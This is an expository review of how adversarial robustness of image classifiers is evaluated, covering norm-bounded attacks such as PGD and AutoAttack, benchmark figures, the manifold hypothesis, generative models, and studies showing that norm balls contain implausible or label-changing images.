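# Pixel-space norm limits, implausible inputs and latent-space constraints in robustness evaluation

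## Adversarial examples, norm limits and generative models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it in image-recognition systems by taking real test images, allowing every pixel to change by a small amount, and searching for a combination of changes that causes an error. The set of changed inputs that a test allows is its threat model. The usual threat model is easy to write down, but it includes many images that could not have come from the source of the real ones. Some researchers therefore search for errors among the outputs of a generative model, a program that has learned from examples to produce new images of the same kind.

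### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. An input image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called pixel space. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable parameters θ. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which increases as the network assigns less probability to the correct label y.

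Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks with excellent test results misclassify images after changes too small to see. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a very small one for every sample they tried and named the resulting images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Such errors occupy small pockets around an image that random sampling rarely hits but a directed search finds easily.

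In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small input changes to add up to a large change in output. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The change in the total therefore grows with n, even though no single input moves by more than ε.

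### The norm-bounded attack

Write δ for the change, or perturbation, that an attacker adds to x. A norm expresses its size as one number. *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, describes the three in common use. The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the values. The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. All inputs within distance ε of x under one of these norms form a norm ball, and the attack is an optimisation problem over that ball:

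maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here p is 1, 2 or ∞. The attacker receives an input x drawn at random from the task's data distribution and may add any perturbation δ within the limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier misclassifies x + δ. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) called this setting the "standard rules" and found that well over fifty recent papers followed it.

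The most common limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in l_∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value change by up to eight levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the l_2 size of the change is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual l_2 limit of 0.5. But that l_2 limit lets a single value change by 0.5, which is half its range and about sixteen times the l_∞ limit, so each limit allows some changes that the other excludes.

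Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for a solution. It starts at a random point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the ball. Then it repeats. For l_∞ one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which in this norm only means clipping each value back to within ε of the original. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks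 would not find much worse errors, though it cannot exclude a few isolated ones.

Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. Each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the θ that minimises the average, over the data distribution, of the highest loss in the ball around each image. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

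Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation in the threat model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly for l_p balls is NP-hard, even for single-layer networks. An attack yields an upper bound, since a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Certification, which proves that a ball contains no errors, yields a lower bound, often a very loose one. Researchers have repeatedly overestimated defences because they tested them with weak attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018, follow-up work had shown 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their inventors believed.

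*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack in response to this problem. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed. The first two are forms of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. Users have nothing to tune, so they cannot make a model look more robust by tuning the attacks poorly.

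### Why researchers adopted norm limits

Evaluators who use norm limits count errors on perturbed images that nobody has labelled, so they have to assume that each image keeps the label of its original. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that imperceptibly small perturbations do not normally change the class. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the l_∞ norm more exactly, noting that digital images often store only 8 bits per value and discard differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. They also wrote that adversarial training relies on "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

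The argument from storage precision does not justify the limits now in use, such as 8/255, which is eight times the precision of the file. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves used 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that each pixel there is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. For CIFAR-10, the justification depends on how the images look. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) assumes that all images within 8/255 of the original keep its label, and shows that some look partly modified at 16/255. Mądry and colleagues also chose the l_∞ ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity, and called for more comprehensive notions of it.

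Norm limits were also used because they are convenient: a limit takes one number to state, and a search can stay within it by clipping. They also suit proof. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) works with local robustness, the property that a classifier returns the same label everywhere in the ball around a given input. A verification program can sometimes prove this for the whole ball at once. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that the l_p threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but defends it as well defined enough for principled work. It adds that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. That inference looks weaker if the classifier's failures inside the ball are mostly on inputs that never occur.

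Norm limits were still the standard in 2025 and 2026. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed limits: 8/255 in l_∞ and 0.5 in l_2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l_∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 66.56% in l_∞. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 entries in that category and reports that the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images. The best undefended network reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

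*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), still defines an adversarial attack as a search under a limit on the perturbation's size, and notes that attacks on pixels often measure that size with l_p norms. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reported its main results using AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. However, Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, lists reliance on a single norm among the reasons claims of robustness later fail.

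### The manifold hypothesis

Almost every point in pixel space is noise, so an image made by setting 3,072 colour values at random will almost always look something like television static. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Any one photograph can be changed in only a few independent directions that lead to other plausible photographs, such as a turn of an animal's head or a shift in the light. An input that is not on the surface is off-manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is an input on the surface that the classifier gets wrong although its true label is unchanged.

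In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many dimensions the natural images of a single class have. For CIFAR-10, a measure of how variance spreads over directions gave about 10, and a method that uses each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours gave about 20. For ImageNet, where pixel space has 150,528 dimensions, the estimate was also roughly 20. These figures are rough because the neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, and the variance measure gives little weight to directions in which images differ only slightly. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, the images would occupy only a small fraction of pixel space's dimensions.

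They then measured the set of all inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. By the variance measure, this set had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, and random samples from it looked like noise. An undefended network thus confidently classifies a large region of inputs as cats, although natural images of cats occupy very little of that region. The same network had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary test images and a robust accuracy of 0%.

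### Four kinds of generative model

If natural images vary in only a few ways, a short list of numbers might describe each of them. Generative models use this idea, some more literally than others. Each has a generator, a function that turns a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. To make a new image, a program draws a code at random from the prior, usually a standard Gaussian distribution, and passes it through the generator. Attackers can also search over codes. Guo and colleagues name three of the four model families below among the tools for making adversarial examples. The families differ in whether they can compute a likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to a given image.

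A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image and returns a narrow Gaussian distribution over the codes that might have produced it, given as a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The generator, usually called the decoder in this family, maps a code sampled from that distribution to a reconstruction of the image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from the prior, so that codes drawn from the prior will later decode to sensible images. Computing the exact likelihood of an image would require summing over all possible codes, which is intractable. A VAE can instead compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is the average log-probability of reconstructing the image minus the penalty. VAE images tend to be blurry.

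A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real. After training, only the generator is needed to make images, which can be very sharp. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given photograph requires a separate search, and often no code reproduces the photograph exactly. With a code of 128 numbers, for example, the generator can reach at most a 128-dimensional surface in pixel space. A GAN also provides no way to compute an image's likelihood, or even a bound on it.

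A normalising flow is a chain of invertible steps between codes and images. Because every step can run backwards, each image has exactly one code, and the code must have as many numbers as the image: 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A flow therefore does not compress anything. In return it gives the exact likelihood through the change-of-variables formula

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

where z is the code of image x and J is the matrix of derivatives of the map from image to code. The first term is the density of the code under the prior. The second corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes space near x. Training maximises this sum over the real images.

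A diffusion model learns to estimate the Gaussian noise mixed into real images at many different strengths. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, over a few steps to several hundred. Some samplers add fresh randomness along the way. With deterministic samplers, the starting noise serves as a latent code as large as the image. Latent diffusion models save computation by running the process on the compressed codes of an autoencoder and then decoding the result. A diffusion model gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as a VAE does. The deterministic sampler also follows a differential equation, and integrating along its path gives the model's likelihood up to numerical error, but this requires many runs of the network for each image.

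## What a norm limit lets in and what it leaves out

A norm limit controls only how far a changed image lies from its original. Evaluators usually want something else from the image, and they may have any of four other properties in mind. A change is imperceptible if people do not notice it. An image is plausible if it could have come from the data distribution. It is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the task's domain, for instance as some handwritten digit, and label-preserving if it still belongs to the class of its original. Four simple changes are enough to separate all five properties:

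| Change | Close in norm | Imperceptible | Plausible | Valid | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a photograph by one pixel | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding faint structured noise | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Redrawing a 5 as a 6 | yes, in l_0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recolouring a wall in the background | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

No two columns match in every row. People hardly notice the shift, an example from Gilmer and colleagues, but for most images it is large in every l_p norm, because the pixels along every edge take on their neighbours' values. The faint noise is the kind that PGD adds, and no camera produces it. One short stroke that closes the lower loop turns a 5 into a 6. The stroke is easy to see but small in the l_0 norm, which counts how many pixels differ. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, mention the wall as a part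 of an image that looks natural in many colours.

A label-preserving image is always valid, and so is a plausible one if the source supplies only inputs from the task's domain. A valid image, however, may be implausible or have lost its original label, which matters when test images are generated automatically. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) show three images that a digit classifier fails to recognise as the expected digit. People still read one as the 9 it should be, read another as a different digit, and cannot read the third as a digit at all. Only the readable 9 is certainly a mistake by the classifier. They note that many test generators overlook validity and assume that the label is unchanged.

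### A definition without a norm

Attackers who recolour walls or change textures need a definition of success that does not mention l_p distance. Earlier benchmarks described such attacks informally, and Fazlija and colleagues turned the description into a formal one. Take an image x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f assigns to it. Let x′ be the result of a transformation that no l_p limit on the pixels defines. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

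1. Human annotators most often give x′ the same label that they most often give x.
2. f(x′) differs from that label.
3. |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks.

In their own study of human ratings, they set Δ to 0.2. The assumptions about x rule out trivial successes. If f already misclassified x, an attacker could claim a success without changing anything, and if x had two correct labels, the attacker could succeed by changing f's prediction from one to the other. The definition also excludes attacks that generate an image from scratch, since there is no x to compare the image with.

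The rating depends only on how x′ looks on its own, so the recoloured wall can pass even though anyone who sees both versions will spot the difference. The source of the originals sets the standard. ImageNet contains old, badly lit, low-resolution photographs, so an altered image can have those faults and still meet the condition. Attacks that limit the distance moved in a latent space also count as unrestricted, because the pixels can still change by any amount.

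The first condition requires the image to be label-preserving, and the third requires it to be realistic, meaning that people take it for a genuine, unmodified example. Neither requires it to be plausible, so an image with structured noise too faint for people to see could satisfy both even though its source would never have produced it.

### Changes of class inside the ball

Robust accuracy rests on the assumption that no perturbation within the limit changes the true class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* by reversing the usual attack. They looked for small changes that alter the true class but not the classifier's prediction, and called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. In one of their illustrations, a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white.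 This removes most small perturbations and makes the classifier very robust in l_∞. But rounding can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one that they read as a 4, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a change within the norm limit can make people see a different digit in an MNIST image. For each of 100 test images, a program took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them to line up with the test image, and picked the closest. It then altered the test image towards that one within the norm limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The l_0 version succeeded on 55 images, with an average change of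 about 26 of the 784 pixels. The l_∞ version succeeded on 21 images at a limit of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand, the success rates at those two limits were 26% and 88%.

They then tested the altered digits on a network proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under every l_∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 images made automatically at that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is still valid, because it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same within the limit, and changes this large can alter which digit people see.

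Adversarial training makes this problem worse. An undefended network gave the same label as people for 51% of the automatically altered images whose class had changed at a limit of 0.4, while a network trained with PGD did so for 16%. At 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. A robustness score doesn't measure these failures because it counts the original label as correct.

A better norm or a smaller radius does not necessarily solve the problem, because distances between real images are a poor guide to the labels of the images in between. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared norms by how well they separate the MNIST classes. In l_0, l_1 and l_2, some digits of different classes are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The l_∞ norm separates the classes much better. For example, a 7 and a 9 that are neighbours in l_1 differ by 0.996 in l_∞, almost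 the full range of a pixel. A limit of 0.3 should be safe by that measure, yet many of the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues lie only 0.3 from the original, and people read them as another digit.

Shrinking the ball has a drawback too. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that gives one answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere in it. If ε is smaller, the test leaves out larger changes that do not affect the class. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tennis ball. Nearly invisible noise moved it 24.3 in l_2, while replacing the ball with a strawberry moved it only 23.2, so any radius that includes the noise also includes the strawberry. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rose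 hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in saturation, each with an l_∞ size of 240/255, leave it a rose hip, but another change of the same size turns it into a different class, so any radius includes either all four changes or none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that this difficulty extends beyond l_p norms to any measure of distance between inputs, including one that compares their latent codes. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify perfectly by keeping one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

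The limits used on MNIST are unusually large, so its figures do not carry over directly to colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, misclassifying 2,629 perturbed images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images. An image passed if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images failed. In 39% of the failures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of something else. The other failures showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

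That correction is rough because the only human raters were three members of the team. Removing an image can also overstate the network's robustness, since another perturbation in the same ball might fool it without changing the class. But the raters did about 25% worse on the perturbed images than on the unaltered ones, so poor originals do not explain the result. Even at 8/255, it is unsafe to assume that every image in the ball keeps its label.

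Two attacks with the same norm limit can differ greatly in how often they produce such images, depending on how they search. In Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, 399 people labelled original images, adversarial examples meant to look similar to them, and images altered to mislead people as well as the network. On CIFAR-10 with an l_2 limit of 6, people labelled 93% of the originals correctly, 89% of the similar-looking examples and 57% of the deliberately misleading ones. With an l_∞ limit of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. These limits are twelve and three times the usual ones, so the results describe unusually large norm balls.

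For a simple classifier, it is possible to calculate how much of a robust error rate comes from changes of class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, consider a task in which the true class depends on the sign of w\*·x, while the classifier has learned the sign of ŵ·x. They call an attack consistent if it flips the classifier's answer and leaves w\*·x unchanged, which is slightly stricter than preserving the label. With an l_2 limit ε, the two kinds of attack exist under these conditions:

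any attack: ε‖ŵ‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

consistent attack: ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

Here ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ at right angles to w\*. If the two weight vectors are 30 degrees apart, ŵ⊥ is half as long as ŵ, so a consistent attack needs twice the limit. If they point in the same direction, the classifier is perfect and no consistent attack exists, but the standard measure still counts an error on every input within ε of the true boundary between the classes.

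### Small changes outside the ball

Norm limits also exclude changes that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues measured two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A network classified the altered dog image as a cat and the altered horse image as a truck. The altered images were at least 15.83 from their originals in l_2 and at least 0.87 in l_∞, both about thirty times the usual limits for CIFAR-10. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each image had changed.

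*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks made robust to l_∞ perturbations still fail under small rotations and shifts, which fall outside the norm ball. Making the ball large enough to include them would defeat its purpose. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an l_∞ limit of 0.5 or more would allow a uniform mid-grey square to replace any image.

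### The argument from plausibility

Critics of norm limits also object that the norm ball contains perturbed images that keep their label but would never occur in use. They argue that an evaluation should count only errors on inputs that can occur, so an error count that includes these images is misleading.

The ball almost certainly contains implausible inputs. Tramèr and colleagues assume that people can label many inputs that the data distribution never produces, and they mention adversarial examples as a likely case. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces gives a stronger reason to expect such inputs, as the next section explains. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case in the ball, so one implausible input can count against a classifier that is right about every plausible one. A few implausible inputs would make little difference to a test that averaged over the whole ball.

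Whether an evaluation should count only inputs that can occur depends on its purpose. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a classifier will misread its scans when nobody is trying to deceive it. That rate is the probability that the classifier misreads a scan drawn from the hospital's own supply. Scans that never occur don't affect it, so the critics are right in this case. Maryam and colleagues likewise want test images to reflect real operating conditions.

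The relevant inputs are those the classifier will face in use, which may be more varied than its test set. Tramèr and colleagues note that datasets are often a cleaned-up selection of natural inputs. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the altered digits in their study, though a post office could well receive them. A search can establish only that a failure exists. To estimate a failure rate, a hospital testing a scan classifier would also need to know how often scans like the failing one come up.

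Verification also needs a restriction on inputs, because a developer who wants to prove a classifier correct must first state which inputs it has to handle. Muthukumar and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of an adversarial perturbation, which requires the changed input to lie in the task's domain, keep its true label and be misclassified. Their domain is closer to the set of valid inputs than to the set of plausible ones, but a developer could define it more narrowly. A verifier that checks the whole norm ball may reject a good classifier because of one input that the classifier never has to handle. If the proof succeeds, the implausible inputs do no harm, because a guarantee for the whole ball also covers its plausible part. Inputs of another class are more damaging, because a successful proof then guarantees that the classifier gets them wrong.

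### What limits an attacker

An attacker who can submit any pixels has no reason to stay with plausible ones. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They then ask what real attackers have to achieve besides the mistake, and distinguish five cases:

| Requirement on the input | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell it from a given original | no convincing case |
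| It keeps the content of a given original | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| It looks or sounds genuine to people | an advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| It delivers some payload | spam, or malware that must still run |
| None | a face shown to a stolen phone |

None of these attackers has to produce plausible inputs. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers compose images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera. The attacker whose input must seem genuine comes closest to needing plausibility, but only has to convince whoever is watching or listening, and doesn't need realism if nobody is there.

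Gilmer and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much a test restricted to plausible inputs could miss. They attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its l_∞ limit of 0.3. They left the digit and the pixels close to it alone but changed the rest of the background freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and caused an error after a median of six attempts. People can still read the digits in both cases, but MNIST has clean backgrounds, so a test that admitted only plausible MNIST images would have excluded these inputs.

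Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, adds that a failure with no chance of occurring naturally can still matter to an attacker and be a serious security problem. The perturbed images that the fast gradient sign method computes have zero volume in pixel space, yet they cause errors in most undefended networks with very high probability.

An attacker who can ignore plausibility can usually ignore ε as well, so this objection to the argument from plausibility does not justify the norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues consider the common example of someone who alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. That person could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, without machine learning. Attackers can also submit ordinary inputs until the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training can make this easier because it often increases errors on unaltered images, as it did for Mądry and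 colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

A defender could place a filter in front of the classifier to reject implausible inputs. Attackers would then be limited to plausible inputs, as the critics assume, to the extent that the filter works. Gilmer and colleagues are doubtful, because an attacker who knows the filter can design inputs to pass it. They note that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many methods for detecting adversarial examples. A test of a filtered system therefore has to attack the filter and the classifier together.

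## Why norm-bounded perturbations leave the data manifold

Most points in the norm ball around a photograph are images that no camera would produce, and attacks rarely find their errors among the few plausible ones. A classifier with only two inputs shows one reason.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that every input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. The true label is the sign of x₁, and the classifier has learned to return

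sign(x₁ + 10x₂)

The classifier makes no mistakes on the data, because x₂ is always zero there. But from the point (1, 0), the nearest place where its answer changes is about (0.99, −0.099), only 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 away. The change in x₂ makes up 99% of the squared length of that step. An attacker who has to stay on the data line must go from 1 to 0 to change the answer, and the true label changes there too, so this classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples.

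Training does nothing to prevent a weight of 10 on a coordinate that is always zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching coordinate of the training inputs, so the second coordinate's weight keeps its initial value. Yet a norm-bounded test with an l_2 limit of 0.1 counts an error on every input with |x₁| up to 1.005, although the true boundary is within that limit only for inputs with |x₁| up to 0.1.

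### Counting directions

Photographs leave far more directions unused. If the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, the data manifold near each image resembles a flat 20-dimensional space, called the tangent space. The number of remaining pixel-space dimensions, here 3,052, is the manifold's codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a high codimension gives an attacker many directions in which to leave the manifold. A classifier can then separate the classes well on the manifold and still misclassify points close to it.

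The squared length of a step in a random direction is the sum of its squared components along 3,072 perpendicular axes, and each axis contributes an equal share on average. If 20 of the axes span the tangent space, they contribute 20/3,072 of the squared length, or about 0.65%, so the part of the step along the manifold is about 8% as long as the whole step. At the usual l_2 limit of 0.5, the image moves about 0.04 along the manifold and almost 0.5 away from it. Even if the manifold had 200 dimensions, they would contribute only 6.5% of the squared length.

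Attacks, however, follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input rather than stepping at random, and that gradient depends on what the network has learned. If a linear classifier's weights all start at zero, each training update adds a multiple of some training input to them, so the weights stay within the space that the training inputs span. If the data manifold is a flat surface through the origin, the gradient therefore lies entirely within that surface, and moving an input perpendicular to it does not change the classifier's output.

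Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that gradients usually point off the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a low loss almost everywhere on the manifold. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, its gradient there must be perpendicular to the manifold. The argument is weakest near a boundary between classes, where the loss does change along the manifold. It also needs the loss to stay slightly above zero, because a loss of exactly zero would be at its minimum and have no gradient in any direction. The argument does not settle which way the perturbations of real networks point, so researchers have to measure it.

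### Measuring the distance to the manifold

The measurement requires a manifold whose position is known. Stutz and colleagues created one with FONTS, a data set of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it as a 28 × 28 pixel image. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the possible images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

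They attacked small networks with a version of PGD, using an l_∞ limit of 0.3 and stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. For each successful attack, they searched for the six numbers that produced the image closest to the attacked one. In almost all of the 4,377 cases, the closest image was the original, so the distance to the manifold nearly equalled the length of the perturbation.

Stutz and colleagues repeated the test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Its manifold is unknown, so they approximated it near each test image by the flat space through that image and 50 neighbouring ones. The 3,837 attacked images were again about as far from this flat space as from their originals. An attack that keeps the l_2 norm of the change small also produced images well off the manifold. They concluded that perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles.

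That conclusion is stronger than the distances justify. If a fifth of a perturbation's squared length ran along the manifold, the attacked image would still lie 89% of the perturbation's length away from it. For random noise, the figure would be about 99.6% on FONTS and 97% on EMNIST, because the manifolds have so few dimensions. The experiment rules out perturbations that mostly follow the manifold, but it doesn't show whether gradients avoid the manifold more than random directions do. Perturbations also leave the manifold of character images especially easily. As Stutz and colleagues point out, some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so any change to them produces an image with zero probability.

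They use the result to explain why adversarial training needs more data. The network has to learn the task and also learn to ignore noise patterns that never occur in the data. On FONTS, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that adversarial training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently.

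### The likelihood of attacked photographs

Nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs, but a generative model can estimate how likely an image is. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a model called PixelCNN, which goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The product of the probabilities it gives to the actual values is its likelihood for the whole image. The paper reports this likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of colour values. A higher figure means a less likely image, and CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0.

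Song and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with four methods, using a perturbation limit of 8/255. A PixelCNN model trained without access to the network or any attacked images still gave the attacked images much lower likelihoods than clean ones. They also ranked each image's likelihood among those of the training images. Clean test images were spread almost evenly over the ranks, while attacked images were concentrated near the bottom. The difference was clearest for the attacks that made the largest changes.

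Song and colleagues inferred that networks fail on these images because they come from a region the training data do not cover. One of their tests complicates this explanation. Random noise of the same maximum size pushed 9,874 of 10,000 test images above 4.5 bits per dimension, a level only 175 clean images exceeded. An image at that level is less likely than an average one by a factor of 2^4,608. Yet the network still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. An image can therefore be far outside the data distribution without causing an error, and whether it causes one also depends on the direction of the perturbation.

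They reply that nothing in the data makes a classifier tolerate noise. To show this, they describe a classifier that works normally below 4.5 bits and guesses above it. By their calculation, it would classify 90.6% of clean images correctly but only 11.0% of noisy ones. As with the weight on x₂ in the two-dimensional example, the data do not determine how a classifier behaves away from them.

Song and colleagues also built a defence that replaces each input with a more likely image nearby before classifying it. They reported 46% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, but an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced this to 9%. The lower figure does not undermine the likelihood measurements, which concern images made by attackers who ignored PixelCNN.

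More recently, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, studied models that match images with text. They measured distances between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent its inputs, and found that attacked inputs lie further from randomly chosen clean inputs than their unaltered originals do. Attacks on these models work by changing the embeddings, so the result is only weak evidence about distances in pixel space.

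### Class regions that nearly fill pixel space

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with about 3,060 of pixel space's 3,072 dimensions, like the one an undefended network confidently assigns to a class, must pass close to every image. A photograph of a dog would then be close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Because natural images are so rare in pixel space, that input would almost certainly be off the data manifold.

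They worked out the distances for a simple case, in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions. In each of these, the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions. In their simulation for images of CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

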